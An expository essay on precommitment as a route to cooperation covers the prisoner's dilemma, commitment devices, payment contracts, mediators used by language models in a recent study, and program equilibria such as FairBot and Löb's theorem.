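# Precommitment as a Route to Rational Cooperation, and Its Problems

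## What precommitment is and the problem it is meant to solve

Precommitment means fixing one's later action in advance, either by removing an option or by making it so unattractive that one will not take it. A person might sign an enforceable contract, for example, or leave a deposit that she forfeits if she backs out. Some people precommit to protect themselves against what they may come to prefer later, and others to give somebody else grounds for relying on them. The second use connects precommitment with cooperation, since many bargains that would benefit both parties fall through when one can foresee that the other will have no motive to keep its side.

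In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit (1984) imagined a man whose car breaks down at midnight in a desert. The man stops the only other driver there, a stranger. He cannot pay her on the spot, but he promises her a great reward if she drives him home. He never does what he believes will be worse for himself, and he cannot lie convincingly because a blush or his tone of voice always gives him away. Once he is home, paying would only leave him worse off, so he knows that he would not pay. The stranger can tell, and he spends the night in the desert. Later writers usually put the payment in a town and call the story Parfit's hitchhiker.

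Both of them would have preferred the outcome in which she drives and he pays. Parfit argues that the man cannot get this outcome by deciding in the desert to keep his promise, even though that decision would be good for him, because nobody can decide to do what he knows he will not do. To make the decision, he would have to believe that he will sometimes act against his own interest, which the man in the story does not believe. Parfit concludes that the man would be better off if he were trustworthy, disposed to keep his promises even at a loss. Precommitment instead leaves his disposition as it is and changes what he will face when he gets home, so that paying becomes his best option or his only one.

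### The one-shot prisoner's dilemma

Game theorists study the general form of this problem through the prisoner's dilemma. Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher discussed such puzzles at the RAND Corporation in 1950, and the mathematician Albert Tucker came up with the name and the story. In Tucker's story, a prosecutor holds two accomplices in separate cells and offers each leniency for confessing. Each does better by confessing, whatever the other does, but both do worse if both confess than if both stay silent.

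Call silence "cooperating" and confession "defecting", and let the players, Row and Column, receive the following payoffs, Row's first:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 0, 6 |
| **Row defects** | 6, 0 | 2, 2 |

The usual letters for these numbers are T for the temptation to defect on a cooperator (6), R for the reward of mutual cooperation (4), P for the punishment of mutual defection (2), and S for the sucker's payoff (0). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure. "One-shot" means the two players play the game once and never meet again.

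If Column cooperates, Row gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting. Defecting is better for Row in both cases, so game theorists say it strictly dominates cooperating. The same holds for Column. A player who defects always gains 2 and reduces the other's payoff by 4, so when both defect, each ends up 2 worse off than if both had cooperated. Taking turns exploiting each other would also be worse than mutual cooperation, because it would average only 3 each.

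Mutual defection is also the game's only Nash equilibrium, the only outcome from which neither player can gain by changing her own move alone. A player who switches from mutual defection drops from 2 to 0, while one who switches from mutual cooperation rises from 4 to 6. If only one player cooperates, she can rise from 0 to 2 by defecting. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma*, Flood and Dresher seem to have been interested in the game because they saw it as a counterexample to the view that Nash equilibria are the natural solutions of games.

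The dominance argument requires only that each player know her own payoffs. Reassurance does not solve the dilemma, because Row gets more by defecting even if she is certain that Column will cooperate. This distinguishes the dilemma from the stag hunt, in which two hunters can catch a stag together or a hare separately. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, each gets 4 from a shared stag and 3 from a hare, while a hunter who waits for the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who is sure that his partner will hunt the stag does best by joining him, so the two need only trust each other to cooperate.

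### Why moving in turn does not help

The difficulty remains even if one player can watch the other act first. David Hume described such a case in the eighteenth century. Two neighbouring farmers have corn that ripens on successive days, and each needs the other's labour to bring it in. The farmer whose corn ripens second declines to help with the first harvest, because he expects no help in return once his neighbour's corn is safe. Both lose their harvests, in Hume's words, "for want of mutual confidence and security."

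Game theorists solve this game by backward induction, reasoning from the last move to the first. With the payoffs above, if the first player has cooperated, the second gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting, so she defects. If he has defected, she gets 0 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so she still defects. The first player can predict this. He will get 0 if he cooperates and 2 if he defects, so he defects, and each player gets 2, just as when they moved at the same time.

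The second player, however, can now follow a rule for responding to the first player's move. There are four such rules: always cooperate, always defect, do what the first player did, or do the opposite. If she were sure to imitate him, the first player would get 4 by cooperating and 2 by defecting, so he would cooperate. Both would then get 4, so she would benefit from being known to imitate. But once he has cooperated, she can get 6 by defecting, so this pair of strategies is not an equilibrium. In the only equilibrium, the first player defects and the second defects whatever he does.

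Parfit's traveller is the second player. The stranger moves first by driving him or refusing, and he moves second by paying or not. If she refuses, he has nothing left to choose, whereas Hume's second farmer still has a choice after a refusal. Backward induction requires more than dominance did, because the first mover has to know what the second wants and expect the second to act on it. This is a modest requirement in a game of two moves, and in the desert the stranger can meet it by reading the man's face.

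### The idea and its two origins

Some critics, including Robert Sugden and Ken Binmore, object that cooperation in a true prisoner's dilemma is not a problem anyone could solve, because mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium of the game. Precommitment is consistent with this objection because it produces a different game. A player who has given up the option of defecting no longer has the choices shown in the table, and one who will forfeit more than 2 by defecting no longer has the payoffs shown there. A commitment device is anything that changes a player's choices or payoffs in this way, such as a contract, a deposit or a delegate with fixed instructions. A promise or threat is credible when the other party has good reason to expect its maker to carry it out.

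The idea entered economics twice at about the same time, in two papers on unrelated subjects. In *An Essay on Bargaining*, the economist Schelling (1956) asked how a negotiator can get the better of an opponent who knows his limit. His answer was "some voluntary but irreversible sacrifice of freedom of choice." Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer, and the seller knows it. If the buyer merely announces that he will not pay more than $16,000, the seller has no reason to believe him. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him over $21,000 in total, which is more than the house is worth to him. He can show the seller the bet and truthfully say that he won't pay more than $16,000. In a short memoir, *Bargaining as Binding Oneself*, Schelling recalls that he had the idea as a graduate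 student, while reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself. He then saw it used continually during five years in foreign-aid and military negotiations, before he wrote it up at Yale.

The other paper, Strotz's (1955) *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization*, considered a single consumer with no opponent, who spreads a fixed stock of goods over the years ahead and gives pleasures less weight the further off they are. Strotz showed that the consumer will generally not keep to his plan when he reconsiders it later, unless the weight falls by the same factor for every year of delay, so that a pleasure *t* years off has weight *k* to the power *t*. Suppose he weights present pleasures at 1, those a year off at 0.6 and those two years off at 0.5. In 1956 he gives 1957 consumption 1.2 times as much weight as 1958 consumption. When 1957 arrives,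 the ratio rises to 1.67, and he spends what he had meant to save. With weights of 1, 0.8 and 0.64, the ratio is 1.25 in both years and he keeps to his plan.

According to Strotz, a consumer who notices this about himself can respond in two ways. He can choose a more modest plan that allows for his later disobedience, or he can "precommit" his future behaviour, either by closing off options irrevocably or by arranging a penalty for his future self. Strotz took his epigraph from the *Odyssey*, where Ulysses orders his crew to tie him to the mast and to tighten the ropes if he begs for release.

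### Binding oneself against oneself, and binding oneself for others to see

The device may be the same in both papers, but its purpose and the conditions for its success differ. Ulysses wants to restrain his later self, whose desires the Sirens' song will have changed. The ropes hold him whether or not the Sirens know about them. Parfit's traveller has the same preferences in the desert and at home. He would most like to get the ride and keep his money, next to get the ride and pay, and least to stay in the desert. Only his situation changes, because the stranger has already given him the ride by the time he has to pay.

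Unlike a commitment made for self-control, one meant to influence somebody else therefore works only if the other party learns of it, understands it and believes it before choosing. Schelling remarks that the buyer's device is "a needless surrender of flexibility unless it can be made fully evident" to the seller. If Hume's second farmer had privately and irrevocably arranged to repay any help he received, but his neighbour did not know this, the neighbour would still expect nothing from him and would leave him to harvest alone. A private resolution has the same weakness for most people, because others may be unable to tell a sincere resolution from a false one. It would be enough for Parfit's traveller, if he could form one, because his face reveals his intentions.

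Parfit gives a darker case that depends on the same point. An armed robber threatens to shoot a man's children one by one unless he opens his safe. The man has good reason to think that the robber may kill them all even if he complies. He takes a drug that makes him thoroughly irrational for a short while, and he begins to welcome the threats. The robber now has no way to make him open the safe and can only flee. The drug protects the family because its effects are obvious within seconds. If the robber had not noticed them, he might well have carried out his threat.

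Schelling's house buyer uses commitment to take a larger share of a gain at the seller's expense. The same essay also applies commitment to cooperation, and one of its illustrative games has the structure of a prisoner's dilemma, though the essay doesn't use that name. Both players prefer mutual cooperation to the outcome each can secure alone, but each has an incentive to cheat. Schelling observes that if they can move in turn, only one of them needs to be able to commit himself not to cheat, since the other can then go first. If they must move simultaneously, both need to be able to make enforceable promises.

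### Two readings of the ability to bind oneself

Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, distinguishes two senses in which someone can bind herself. In the first, she has extra options. Her situation can be drawn as a decision tree, a diagram that branches wherever she has a choice to make. At each branching point, the ability to bind adds one act for every complete plan she might follow, and that act takes her straight to the outcome the plan would have reached. In the second sense, the tree stays the same, but she has extra willpower, so she always carries out the plans she adopts.

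The first reading also allows partial binding, in which she settles what she will do in some situations and leaves the rest open. Meacham describes this as pruning the decision tree. Hume's second farmer could remove only the branch on which he receives help and gives none, and stay free to do as he likes if his neighbour refuses to help.

Meacham draws the distinction in reply to Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne, who argued in 2004 that agents who follow standard decision theory do better in certain cases if they can bind themselves. In one case, Satan offers Eve an apple cut into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the last. The whole apple is worth 1 unit of utility to her, and each piece is worth its share of that. If she takes infinitely many pieces, she is expelled from Eden and loses 10 units. Taking any given piece makes her better off whatever she does about the others, so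 she takes them all and finishes at 1 − 10 = −9, which is worse than the 0 she would get by refusing them all. If she could bind herself to take the first ten pieces and no more, she would finish just short of 1 and remain in Eden.

More willpower would not have helped Eve. If she plans according to standard decision theory and carries out her plan, she ends up where she would have anyway. If she carries out a plan that violates the theory, she no longer follows it. The claim that binding helps agents who follow the theory is therefore true on the first reading and false on the second.

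The difference determines where to look for a way to secure cooperation. If binding is an option, the theory of rational choice can stay as it is, and the question is whether a suitable device exists, such as a court or a third party who will hold a deposit. If binding is willpower, no device is needed, but someone has to explain why a rational person would pay the stranger at the end of the drive when nothing makes her. Philosophers who think she might rationally do so call this resolute choice. *Commitment and Resoluteness in Rational Choice* (Andreou 2022) also treats precommitment devices and resoluteness separately. Meacham concedes that the line between the two is not perfectly sharp, because one could describe a person with an iron will as someone for whom making the plan is itself an act that leads to its outcome. In what follows, "precommitment" refers to binding as an option.

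### Promises, intentions, reputation and repeated play

An everyday promise is only words, and it does not change the maker's later options or their consequences. Parfit's traveller makes such a promise, and it does not help him. A promise becomes a precommitment when something makes it binding. Schelling points out that textbooks list the "right" to be sued among the privileges of a corporation. This sounds like a burden, but without it nobody would lend to the corporation or sign a contract with it. He also describes a kidnapper who would like to release his victim and a victim who would gladly promise not to inform on him. Both may search desperately for a way to make that promise binding and fail to find one. The person who receives a promise can also release its maker, whereas the buyer's bet is worthless if the seller can get the buyer out of it, for instance by paying the third party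 a modest sum to cancel.

An intention is even less binding than a spoken promise. If the other player could see the intention clearly, she would still not know whether the player who holds it will act on it later. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, in discussing players whose intentions are visible to others, asks why anyone should expect a player to carry out an intention when the player would benefit from ignoring it.

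Reputation is harder to separate from precommitment, because it can serve as a precommitment device. Schelling calls the pledge of one's reputation a potent means of commitment and sometimes the only one. A union that announces its demand in public, with other employers watching, will damage its reputation if it backs down. People bind themselves by staking a good reputation on a particular undertaking, not merely by having one. The stake matters only if others will learn what happened and the person will need their trust again. Neither condition holds for two strangers who part for good after a drive at night.

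Repeated play can sustain cooperation without binding either player. Suppose that the two players meet again after each round with probability *p*, and that each will cooperate until the other defects and then defect forever. Steady cooperation is worth 4/(1 − *p*) to each of them. Defecting at once brings 6 now and 2 in every later round, or 6 + 2*p*/(1 − *p*) in all. Cooperation is at least as good when *p* is one half or more. Both players keep all their options in every round, but the prospect of future rounds restrains them. If they know which round is the last, this reasoning fails by backward induction. They will defect in the last round, so they have nothing to protect in the round before it, and so on back to the first. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, reports little difference between how people actually play long games of fixed length and games of uncertain length,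 except in the final few rounds. It takes this as a sign that the backward induction argument assumes more rationality and mutual knowledge than real players have.

A single exchange can sometimes gain this advantage if it is split into smaller ones. Schelling supposes that two people each agree to give a million dollars to the Red Cross on condition that the other does. Whoever pays first risks being cheated. If they divide the sum into many small contributions and take turns paying, neither risks more than one instalment at a time, and each has a reason to keep the other's trust while instalments remain. The last instalment is still a one-shot game if both know that it is the last, so the method limits the loss from cheating but doesn't remove the motive for it.

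## When it pays one party to bind itself

A player can change what she will do later by removing an option, attaching a penalty to it, or handing the choice to someone with different incentives. In the sequential prisoner's dilemma, if the first player cooperates, the second gets 4 by cooperating and 6 by defecting. Suppose that cooperating means paying him money she owes. If she locks the money in a box and gives him the only key, she can no longer defect. If she signs a contract that fines her 3 for cheating him, she can still defect, but she would get 3 instead of 4, so she prefers to cooperate. She can also leave the money with an agent who earns a fee only if he treats the first player as the first player treated her. The agent gets no share of the 2 she would gain by defecting, so he prefers to earn his fee.

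These devices have different weaknesses. A player who deletes an option cannot get it back, even if she later has an excellent reason to use it. If she faces a penalty instead, she can still pay it and do as she likes. An agent is useful only if she cannot give him new instructions after the first player has moved.

### McClennen's game

In 1985 the philosopher Edward McClennen described a game in which both players gain if one of them gives up an option. Column moves second, and Yudkowsky (2010), in *Timeless Decision Theory*, gives the payoffs as follows, Row's first:

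| | Column plays No-U | Column plays U |
|---|---|---|
| **Row plays No-D** | 4, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **Row plays D** | 3, 1 | 2, 2 |

Column does better with U whatever Row does. If Row plays No-D, she gets 4 from U rather than 3, and if he plays D, she gets 2 rather than 1. Row has no dominant move, because No-D is better for him if Column plays No-U (4 rather than 3), but D is better if she plays U (2 rather than 1). He expects her to play U, so he plays D, and each of them gets 2. Both would have preferred No-D and No-U, which would have given Row 4 and Column 3.

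McClennen holds Column responsible for this, because the only obstacle to cooperation is her own disposition to take the larger payoff. She cannot blame Row for being uncooperative, since he would play No-D if he could count on her to play No-U.

Suppose Column gives up U and Row knows it. Row now chooses between 4 and 3, so he plays No-D, and Column gets 3 instead of 2. She could not have got 4 anyway, since Row would never have played No-D while she was free to play U. The device is worth using if it reduces her payoff by less than 1. If it reduces her payoff by 0.2, she finishes with 2.8. A fine of more than 1 for playing U would work as well as removing it, because U gives her 1 more than her other option whatever Row does.

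McClennen regards paying for such a device as second best. If Row could rely on Column to play No-U without it, she would keep the 0.2. The purchase also leaves her worse off than doing nothing if Row does not know about it, because he then plays D and she gets 1 minus the price. Yudkowsky remarks that she would be wiser to bind herself to No-U only if Row plays No-D. She would then get 2 before the price even if Row misunderstood her, and Row would have a stronger reason to play No-D, since D would bring him 2 instead of 3.

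### Penalty and price in the sequential dilemma

The second player in the sequential prisoner's dilemma is in much the same position as Column. She would benefit if the first player cooperated, and he refuses only because he expects her to defect. Let *f* be the fine she pays if she defects on a cooperator. If he cooperates, she gets 6 − *f* by defecting and 4 by cooperating, so she cooperates if *f* is greater than 2, or, in general, greater than T − R. The first player can then expect 4 if he cooperates and 2 if he defects, so he cooperates.

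The fine must apply only when she defects after the first player has cooperated. If a fine of more than 2 applied to every defection, she would also cooperate after he had defected, because cooperating would bring her 0 and defecting less than 0. He would then defect and get 6, leaving her with nothing.

She pays the price of the device whether or not she cooperates, but she pays the fine only if she defects. With the device she gets 4 minus the price, and without it she gets 2, so it is worth buying at any price below 2, or in general below R − P. The first player also gains 2, although he has not bound himself, so he should be willing to contribute. Together they could afford a device that costs up to 4.

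This calculation assumes that nobody ever fines her by mistake. If mistakes happen, a heavier fine costs her more even when she cooperates. Suppose a court always fines her when she defects but also fines her one time in ten when she cooperates. The fine *f* deters her only if 0.9*f* is greater than 2, so it has to be more than about 2.2. A fine of that size costs her about 0.22 on average when she cooperates. If the parties set the fine at 20 to be safe, mistaken fines cost her 2 on average, which cancels her entire gain from cooperation.

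She may also regret having bound herself if circumstances change. Suppose there is one chance in ten that keeping her side of the bargain will reduce her payoff by 10. If she has deleted the option of defecting, she gets 4 nine times in ten and −6 otherwise, an average of 3, so the device is worth only 1 to her instead of 2. If she has instead agreed to a fine of 3, she can defect in the bad case, pay the fine and still get 3, which raises her average to 3.9. The first player still does better by cooperating, because he gets 4 nine times in ten and 0 otherwise, an average of 3.6, compared with 2 if he defects. A moderate fine can therefore be better for her than an unbreakable commitment, as long as it is large enough to deter her from defecting in ordinary circumstances.

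### Why one-sided binding fails when both move at once

Now suppose the players move simultaneously and Row binds himself to cooperate whatever Column does. Column can see this, and she gets 4 if she cooperates and 6 if she defects, so she defects and Row gets 0. He would have got 2 if he had stayed free to defect, so the commitment leaves him 2 worse off, in addition to whatever he gave up to make it.

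Column gained by binding herself in McClennen's game because Row's best reply to No-U was the move she wanted. This would not work in the prisoner's dilemma, where the best reply to someone who is certain to cooperate is to defect.

The players do no better if each can buy such a device. If both bind themselves to cooperate, each gets 4 before paying for the device. If only one does, that player gets 0 and the other gets 6, and if neither does, each gets 2. These are the payoffs of the original game, so deciding whether to bind oneself is also a prisoner's dilemma, and each player does better by not doing it. Row can avoid this problem by making his commitment depend on Column's, or he can leave his own move open and commit himself to paying her if she cooperates.

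### Paying the other player to cooperate

The economist Hal Varian proposed in 1994 that each player should make a binding offer, before the game, to pay the other for cooperating. Suppose that both offer 3. If both cooperate, the payments cancel and each gets 4. If Row cooperates and Column defects, Row gets 0 plus Column's payment of 3, and Column gets 6 less 3. The game then looks like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
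|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 4, 4 | 3, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 3 | 2, 2 |

Cooperating is now better for each player whatever the other does. Each has given the other a reason to cooperate without promising to do so itself.

Andreoni and Varian (1999), in *Preplay contracting in the Prisoners' Dilemma*, tested the scheme in the laboratory, using a game with unequal payoffs. One player received 9 for defecting on a cooperator, 6 for mutual cooperation, 3 for mutual defection and 0 for being exploited, and the other received 11, 7, 4 and 0. In theory the first should offer 4 and the second 3. Each offer equals the other player's gain from defecting, so both players are indifferent between cooperating and defecting. If the players can offer only whole numbers, offers of 5 and 4 are also an equilibrium, and make cooperation strictly better for both. According to Charness, Fréchette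 and Qin (2005), in *Endogenous Transfers in the Prisoner's Dilemma Game*, allowing offers raised the cooperation rate from 26% to 50%. Andreoni and Varian call this encouraging, but they also find signs that their subjects' tastes for cooperation and equity may have played a part.

Charness and colleagues then ran a larger experiment with three other prisoner's dilemmas. They held nine sessions of 16 people each at the University of California, Santa Barbara. For each game, players in two sessions could make offers and players in a third could not. Everyone played 25 rounds within a fixed group of four. Cooperation rates ranged from 11% to 18% without offers and from 43% to 68% with them. Some players may have cooperated in the hope that others in their group would do the same in later rounds, but players who could not make offers also met repeatedly and seldom cooperated.

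In these games, players still had to coordinate even after making well-chosen offers. In one game, mutual cooperation paid 40 and 52, and mutual defection paid 28 and 24. If the first player offered 12 and the second 16, mutual cooperation paid 44 and 48 and became an equilibrium, but mutual defection remained one too. Each player did best to cooperate only if she expected the other to. Players cooperated most often when the two offers were equal, and more often when the offers narrowed the gap between their payoffs from mutual cooperation than when the offers widened it.

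The scheme restricts players to one kind of promise, a payment for the other's cooperation. In *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms*, Jackson and Wilkie (2000) let each player make any binding promise of payment, including one that depends on his own move. They assumed that each player knows all the payoffs and that contracts cost nothing and always hold. They found that the players often fail to reach an efficient outcome, one that nobody could improve on without making somebody worse off, because each player uses his promises to turn the game to his own advantage. Many economists would expect an efficient outcome under these conditions.

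Their example is a prisoner's dilemma in which T, R, P and S are 4, 2, 0 and −1. If each player promises 2 for the other's cooperation, mutual cooperation is an equilibrium and pays 2 each. But Row can do better by changing his promise while Column's stays the same. He promises to pay her slightly more than 1 if she cooperates, and the same amount again if he himself cooperates. The second payment cancels more than half of the reward she has offered him, so defecting is his best move again. Column now expects him to defect. She would get 0 by defecting and slightly more than 0 by cooperating, so she cooperates. Row gets 4, pays her slightly more than 1 and keeps nearly 3.

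A player's solo payoff, as Jackson and Wilkie call it, is the most he could secure if he alone could make promises. When there are only two players, cooperation can survive only if it gives each of them at least his solo payoff. Row's solo payoff in the example is 3, which he gets by defecting and paying 1 to Column to cooperate anyway. Mutual cooperation gives each player only 2, so it does not survive.

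Such promises do not always fail in the prisoner's dilemma. Jackson and Wilkie show that mutual cooperation can survive if the payoffs are 4, 3, 1 and 0, because the solo payoff is again 3 but cooperation also yields 3. The same holds for the game with payoffs 6, 4, 2 and 0. A player who means to defect has to pay the other 2 to make her cooperate anyway, which leaves him 4, the same as he gets from mutual cooperation. But if the temptation payoff were 7 instead of 6, his solo payoff would be 5 and cooperation would fail.

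A third party makes cooperation much easier to sustain. When there are only two players, Row can promise to pay Column a large sum if he defects, but she can promise to refund it, which removes his reason not to defect. If he promises the same sum to each of two people, Column would have to refund twice what she receives. Jackson and Wilkie show that adding somebody who has no move and no other stake in the game is enough to make mutual cooperation sustainable in the same game where it failed with two players. They compare this arrangement to putting deposits in escrow.

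### Contracts and mediators among language models

The most recent comparison of such devices comes from AI research. In *CoopEval*, Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had language models play four games with each other: a prisoner's dilemma, a three-player public goods game, a trust game and the traveller's dilemma, in which each of two players gains by naming a slightly lower price than the other. They tested six models from 2024 and 2025, counting Gemini 3 Flash with and without reasoning as two, and told each model to maximise its own points.

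In one condition, the models could adopt a contract that moved points between players depending on what they did. In another, they could delegate their move to a mediator whose plan everybody knew in advance. With payoffs of 6, 4, 2 and 0, for instance, a mediator could cooperate for both players if both delegate, and defect for a player who delegates alone. If one player delegates, the other then gets 4 by delegating too and at most 2 by not delegating. Before they played, each model proposed a contract or mediator, and the models voted to choose one.

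Without a device, every model except GPT-4o defected nearly all the time. GPT-4o, the oldest, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. The researchers scored the results on a scale where 0% is the payoff when everyone defects and 100% is the payoff when everyone cooperates. The models averaged 7% without a device, about 70% with mediators and 80% with contracts. They reached 59% when they played repeatedly with the same partner, and no more than 32% when they changed partners but could see each partner's record.

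These percentages measure points, not how often the models cooperated, and a contract can shift points from one player to another. Gemini 3 Flash without reasoning averaged 114% under contracts, more than it would have earned if everyone had cooperated. Claude Sonnet 4.5 averaged 56%, and the researchers describe it as sometimes overly nice in this condition. The weaker models also had trouble using the devices. GPT-4o reached only 24% with mediators, and it sometimes identified delegating as its best move but randomised anyway to "stay unpredictable".

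The researchers also simulated a population in which users gradually switch to whichever models earn the most. Payoffs rose to almost 100% under both contracts and mediators but fell to 2% without either device. This suggests that the devices do not depend on the players' goodwill, since selection for high earnings made cooperation more common. But the experiment provided perfect enforcement for free. Each pairing of models also played each game only three times under each condition, so the averages are more reliable than any single result.

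Tewolde and colleagues cite Jackson and Wilkie as showing that one-sided promises of payment will not achieve cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma. This is broader than the original result. The dilemma in Tewolde and colleagues' own experiment has payoffs of 3, 2, 1 and 0. A player could defect and pay the other 1 to cooperate, but he would end up with 2, the same as he would get from mutual cooperation. One-sided promises could therefore sustain cooperation in that game, at least in theory.

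### Why dilemmas persist although devices exist

Andreou considers an objection to treating these dilemmas as a serious problem. If people can precommit, it seems they could escape a prisoner's dilemma as soon as they noticed it, so such dilemmas should not last. A person or group that fails to use a precommitment device would then be showing that it never cared much about its professed goal, and we should call it hypocritical instead of weak-willed.

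Andreou replies that the objection assumes a suitable device is at hand. People may not be able to identify one, or the one they need may not be available. Her example is a persistent procrastinator who wants a comfortable retirement but may prefer, each month, to leave the saving to her later selves. A standing order to a savings account would solve the problem, but the procrastinator has to find an account and fill in the forms, and she can put that off as easily as she put off saving. Andreou calls this second-order procrastination. It can affect someone who sincerely cares about the goal, so failing to use a device does not prove that she is a hypocrite.

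This explains failures of self-control better than it explains defection between strangers. Two people who play once and simultaneously may have good reason not to buy an unconditional device even when one is available, since whoever binds himself alone will be exploited. Access to a suitable device doesn't guarantee cooperation either. Andreoni and Varian gave their subjects a ready-made way to contract with each other, and the cooperation rate reached only 50%.

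## Commitments that depend on the other party's commitment

When both players move at once, Row cannot safely bind himself to cooperate whatever Column does, because she would then defect. He would do better to bind himself to cooperate only if she does, and she would like to bind herself in the same way. But each player's rule settles that player's move only once the other's move is fixed.

Suppose each player has a binding rule to imitate the other. Mutual cooperation and mutual defection both satisfy the two rules, so the rules don't determine which one occurs. Now suppose Row must imitate Column, and Column must do the opposite of Row. If Row cooperates, Column must defect, but then Row's rule requires Row to defect. If Row defects, Column must cooperate, but then Row's rule requires Row to cooperate. No outcome satisfies both rules, so a court could not enforce them both.

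This circle does not arise when one player moves first, because the second can respond to a definite move. If the players move simultaneously, they need conditional rules that produce a definite result when applied to each other.

### Howard's levels

Nigel Howard was probably the first to study such rules systematically, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. He avoided the circle by ranking them in levels. At the lowest level, each player simply cooperates or defects. At the next level, Column has the same four rules as the second player in the sequential game, such as imitating Row or doing the opposite. One level higher, Row chooses whether to cooperate or defect in response to each of Column's four rules, which gives him sixteen possible rules. Each rule depends only on rules at lower levels, so every combination has exactly one outcome.

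Cooperation first becomes an equilibrium at the third level. Column imitates Row, while Row cooperates if Column's rule is to imitate him and defects otherwise. Both get 4. If Column switches to always defecting, Row defects too and she gets 2. If she switches to always cooperating or to doing the opposite of what Row does, she cooperates while Row defects, and she gets 0. Row cannot gain by switching either, because Column would imitate his defection and he would get 2. Howard found that every higher level also has an equilibrium in which both players get 4.

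The two players have different parts in this arrangement, however, and the ranking does not determine who takes which part or how many levels there should be. Two strangers would have to settle both questions before their rules could work together.

### Danielson's agents

The philosopher Peter Danielson asked what kind of agent would do well against many different opponents, rather than how a person should play a particular game. His agents are computer programs that can read and run each other. Someone who lets a program play for her has precommitted, because a program, unlike an intention, leaves her nothing to reconsider when the time comes to act.

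This circularity also causes a practical problem. If two programs each try to work out the other's move and do the opposite, they will probably run forever without making a move. A successful program has to produce a move against a variety of opponents, including copies of itself, and earn a good payoff. A program that always defects gets only 2 against its copy, and one that always cooperates gets 0 against any program that recognises and exploits it.

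Danielson wrote two programs that do better. One approximates Gauthier's constrained maximizer, which cooperates if the other player would cooperate in return. The other approximates what Danielson calls reciprocal cooperation, which means cooperating only if the other player would respond to cooperation with cooperation and to defection with defection. Both programs cooperate with their own copies and with each other, and both defect against a program that always defects. Against a program that always cooperates, the constrained maximizer cooperates and gets 4, while the reciprocal cooperator defects and gets 6. But the constrained maximizer still never reaches a decision against some opponents.

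### Programs that cooperate with exact copies

In 2004 Moshe Tennenholtz formalized this setting. Each player submits a program that receives the other program's source code and then outputs a move. A pair of programs is a program equilibrium if it is a Nash equilibrium of the game of choosing programs, meaning that neither player could do better by submitting a different program.

Tennenholtz's program compares the other program's text with its own, then cooperates if they are identical and defects otherwise. Oesterheld (2022) reports in *A Note on the Compatibility of Different Robust Program Equilibria* that McAfee, J. V. Howard (a different Howard) and Rubinstein had all published the same idea earlier. The program avoids the circle because it does not have to predict anything, and a comparison of two texts always finishes. It needs access to its own text, but programmers know how to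 write quines, which are programs that reproduce their own text.

If both players submit this program, each gets 4. If Column submits anything else, Row's program defects and she gets at most 2, so she has no reason to change. Row runs little risk by submitting it, because it never leaves him with less than 2. The program even works in Jackson and Wilkie's example with payoffs of 4, 2, 0 and −1, where promises of payment failed. There, if the players cannot also make such promises, anyone who replaces the program gets at most 0 instead of 2.

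However, these programs cooperate only if their texts match exactly. Critch (2016), in *Parametric Bounded Löb's Theorem and Robust Cooperation of Bounded Agents*, points out that adding a comment to one copy makes the two programs defect against each other, even though a comment has no effect on what a program does. Writing one in C++ and the other in Python has the same result. Interviewed by Filan (2026) in *49*, an episode of the podcast AXRP, Oesterheld gives the example of one player who writes "if the programs are equal, cooperate, otherwise defect" and another who writes "if they are different, defect, otherwise cooperate". The two programs express the same rule, but because their texts differ, both defect and each player gets 2.

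Players who can talk beforehand can agree on a program text, but players who write their programs separately are unlikely to produce the same one. A program could contain a list of acceptable texts, but Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) object in *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma* that someone would then have to identify all the suitable partners in advance. They wanted a program that could determine whether a new opponent was worth cooperating with.

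### Programs that look for a proof

If two programs each try to find out what the other will do by running it, they will never finish, because the first runs the second, which runs the first, and so on. Barasz and colleagues study a program called FairBot, which Vladimir Slepnev had described in an unpublished draft. FairBot instead searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it. It cooperates if it finds one and defects otherwise.

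When FairBot meets its copy, the two programs cooperate, because of a result in logic called Löb's theorem. Each program needs a proof that the other will cooperate before it cooperates itself, so it seems that both should fail to find one and defect. Critch says that he has seen dozens of mathematicians and computer scientists consider what the programs will do, and all of them, himself included, got it wrong at first.

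Löb's theorem applies to formal systems that include Peano arithmetic, the standard axioms for the whole numbers. If such a system can prove the sentence "if P is provable, then P is true", it can also prove P itself. This is surprising because it seems that a reliable system should be able to prove that sentence for any P. Critch illustrates this with the Riemann hypothesis, an unproved conjecture. If the system could prove "if the Riemann hypothesis is provable, then it is true", it could also prove the hypothesis, even if the hypothesis were false.

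The usual proof relies on the fact that these systems can express sentences about their own provability. Let L be the sentence "if L is provable, then P is true", and suppose the system has already proved "if P is provable, then P is true". It can then reason as follows:

1. Suppose L is provable. Then it is also provable that L is provable, because the system can check the proof.
2. L states that P is true if L is provable. Putting this together with step 1 gives a proof of P. So if L is provable, P is provable.
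3. The system has already proved that if P is provable, P is true. So if L is provable, P is true.
4. This is exactly what L states, so the system has now proved L.
5. L is therefore provable, and by step 3 P is true. The system has proved P.

Let P be the sentence "both FairBots cooperate". If P is provable, each program can find a proof that the other cooperates, so each cooperates and P is true. This follows from the code of the two programs, so the system can prove "if P is provable, then P is true". By Löb's theorem, it can prove P. Each FairBot finds the proof and cooperates.

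It matters that FairBot looks for a proof of cooperation rather than defection. Oesterheld explains to Filan that the logic would be the same if the moves were called A and B. Two programs that each output A if they can prove that the other outputs A, and B otherwise, will both output A, even if A is defection. Filan compares looking for a proof of cooperation to choosing a good self-fulfilling prophecy over a bad one.

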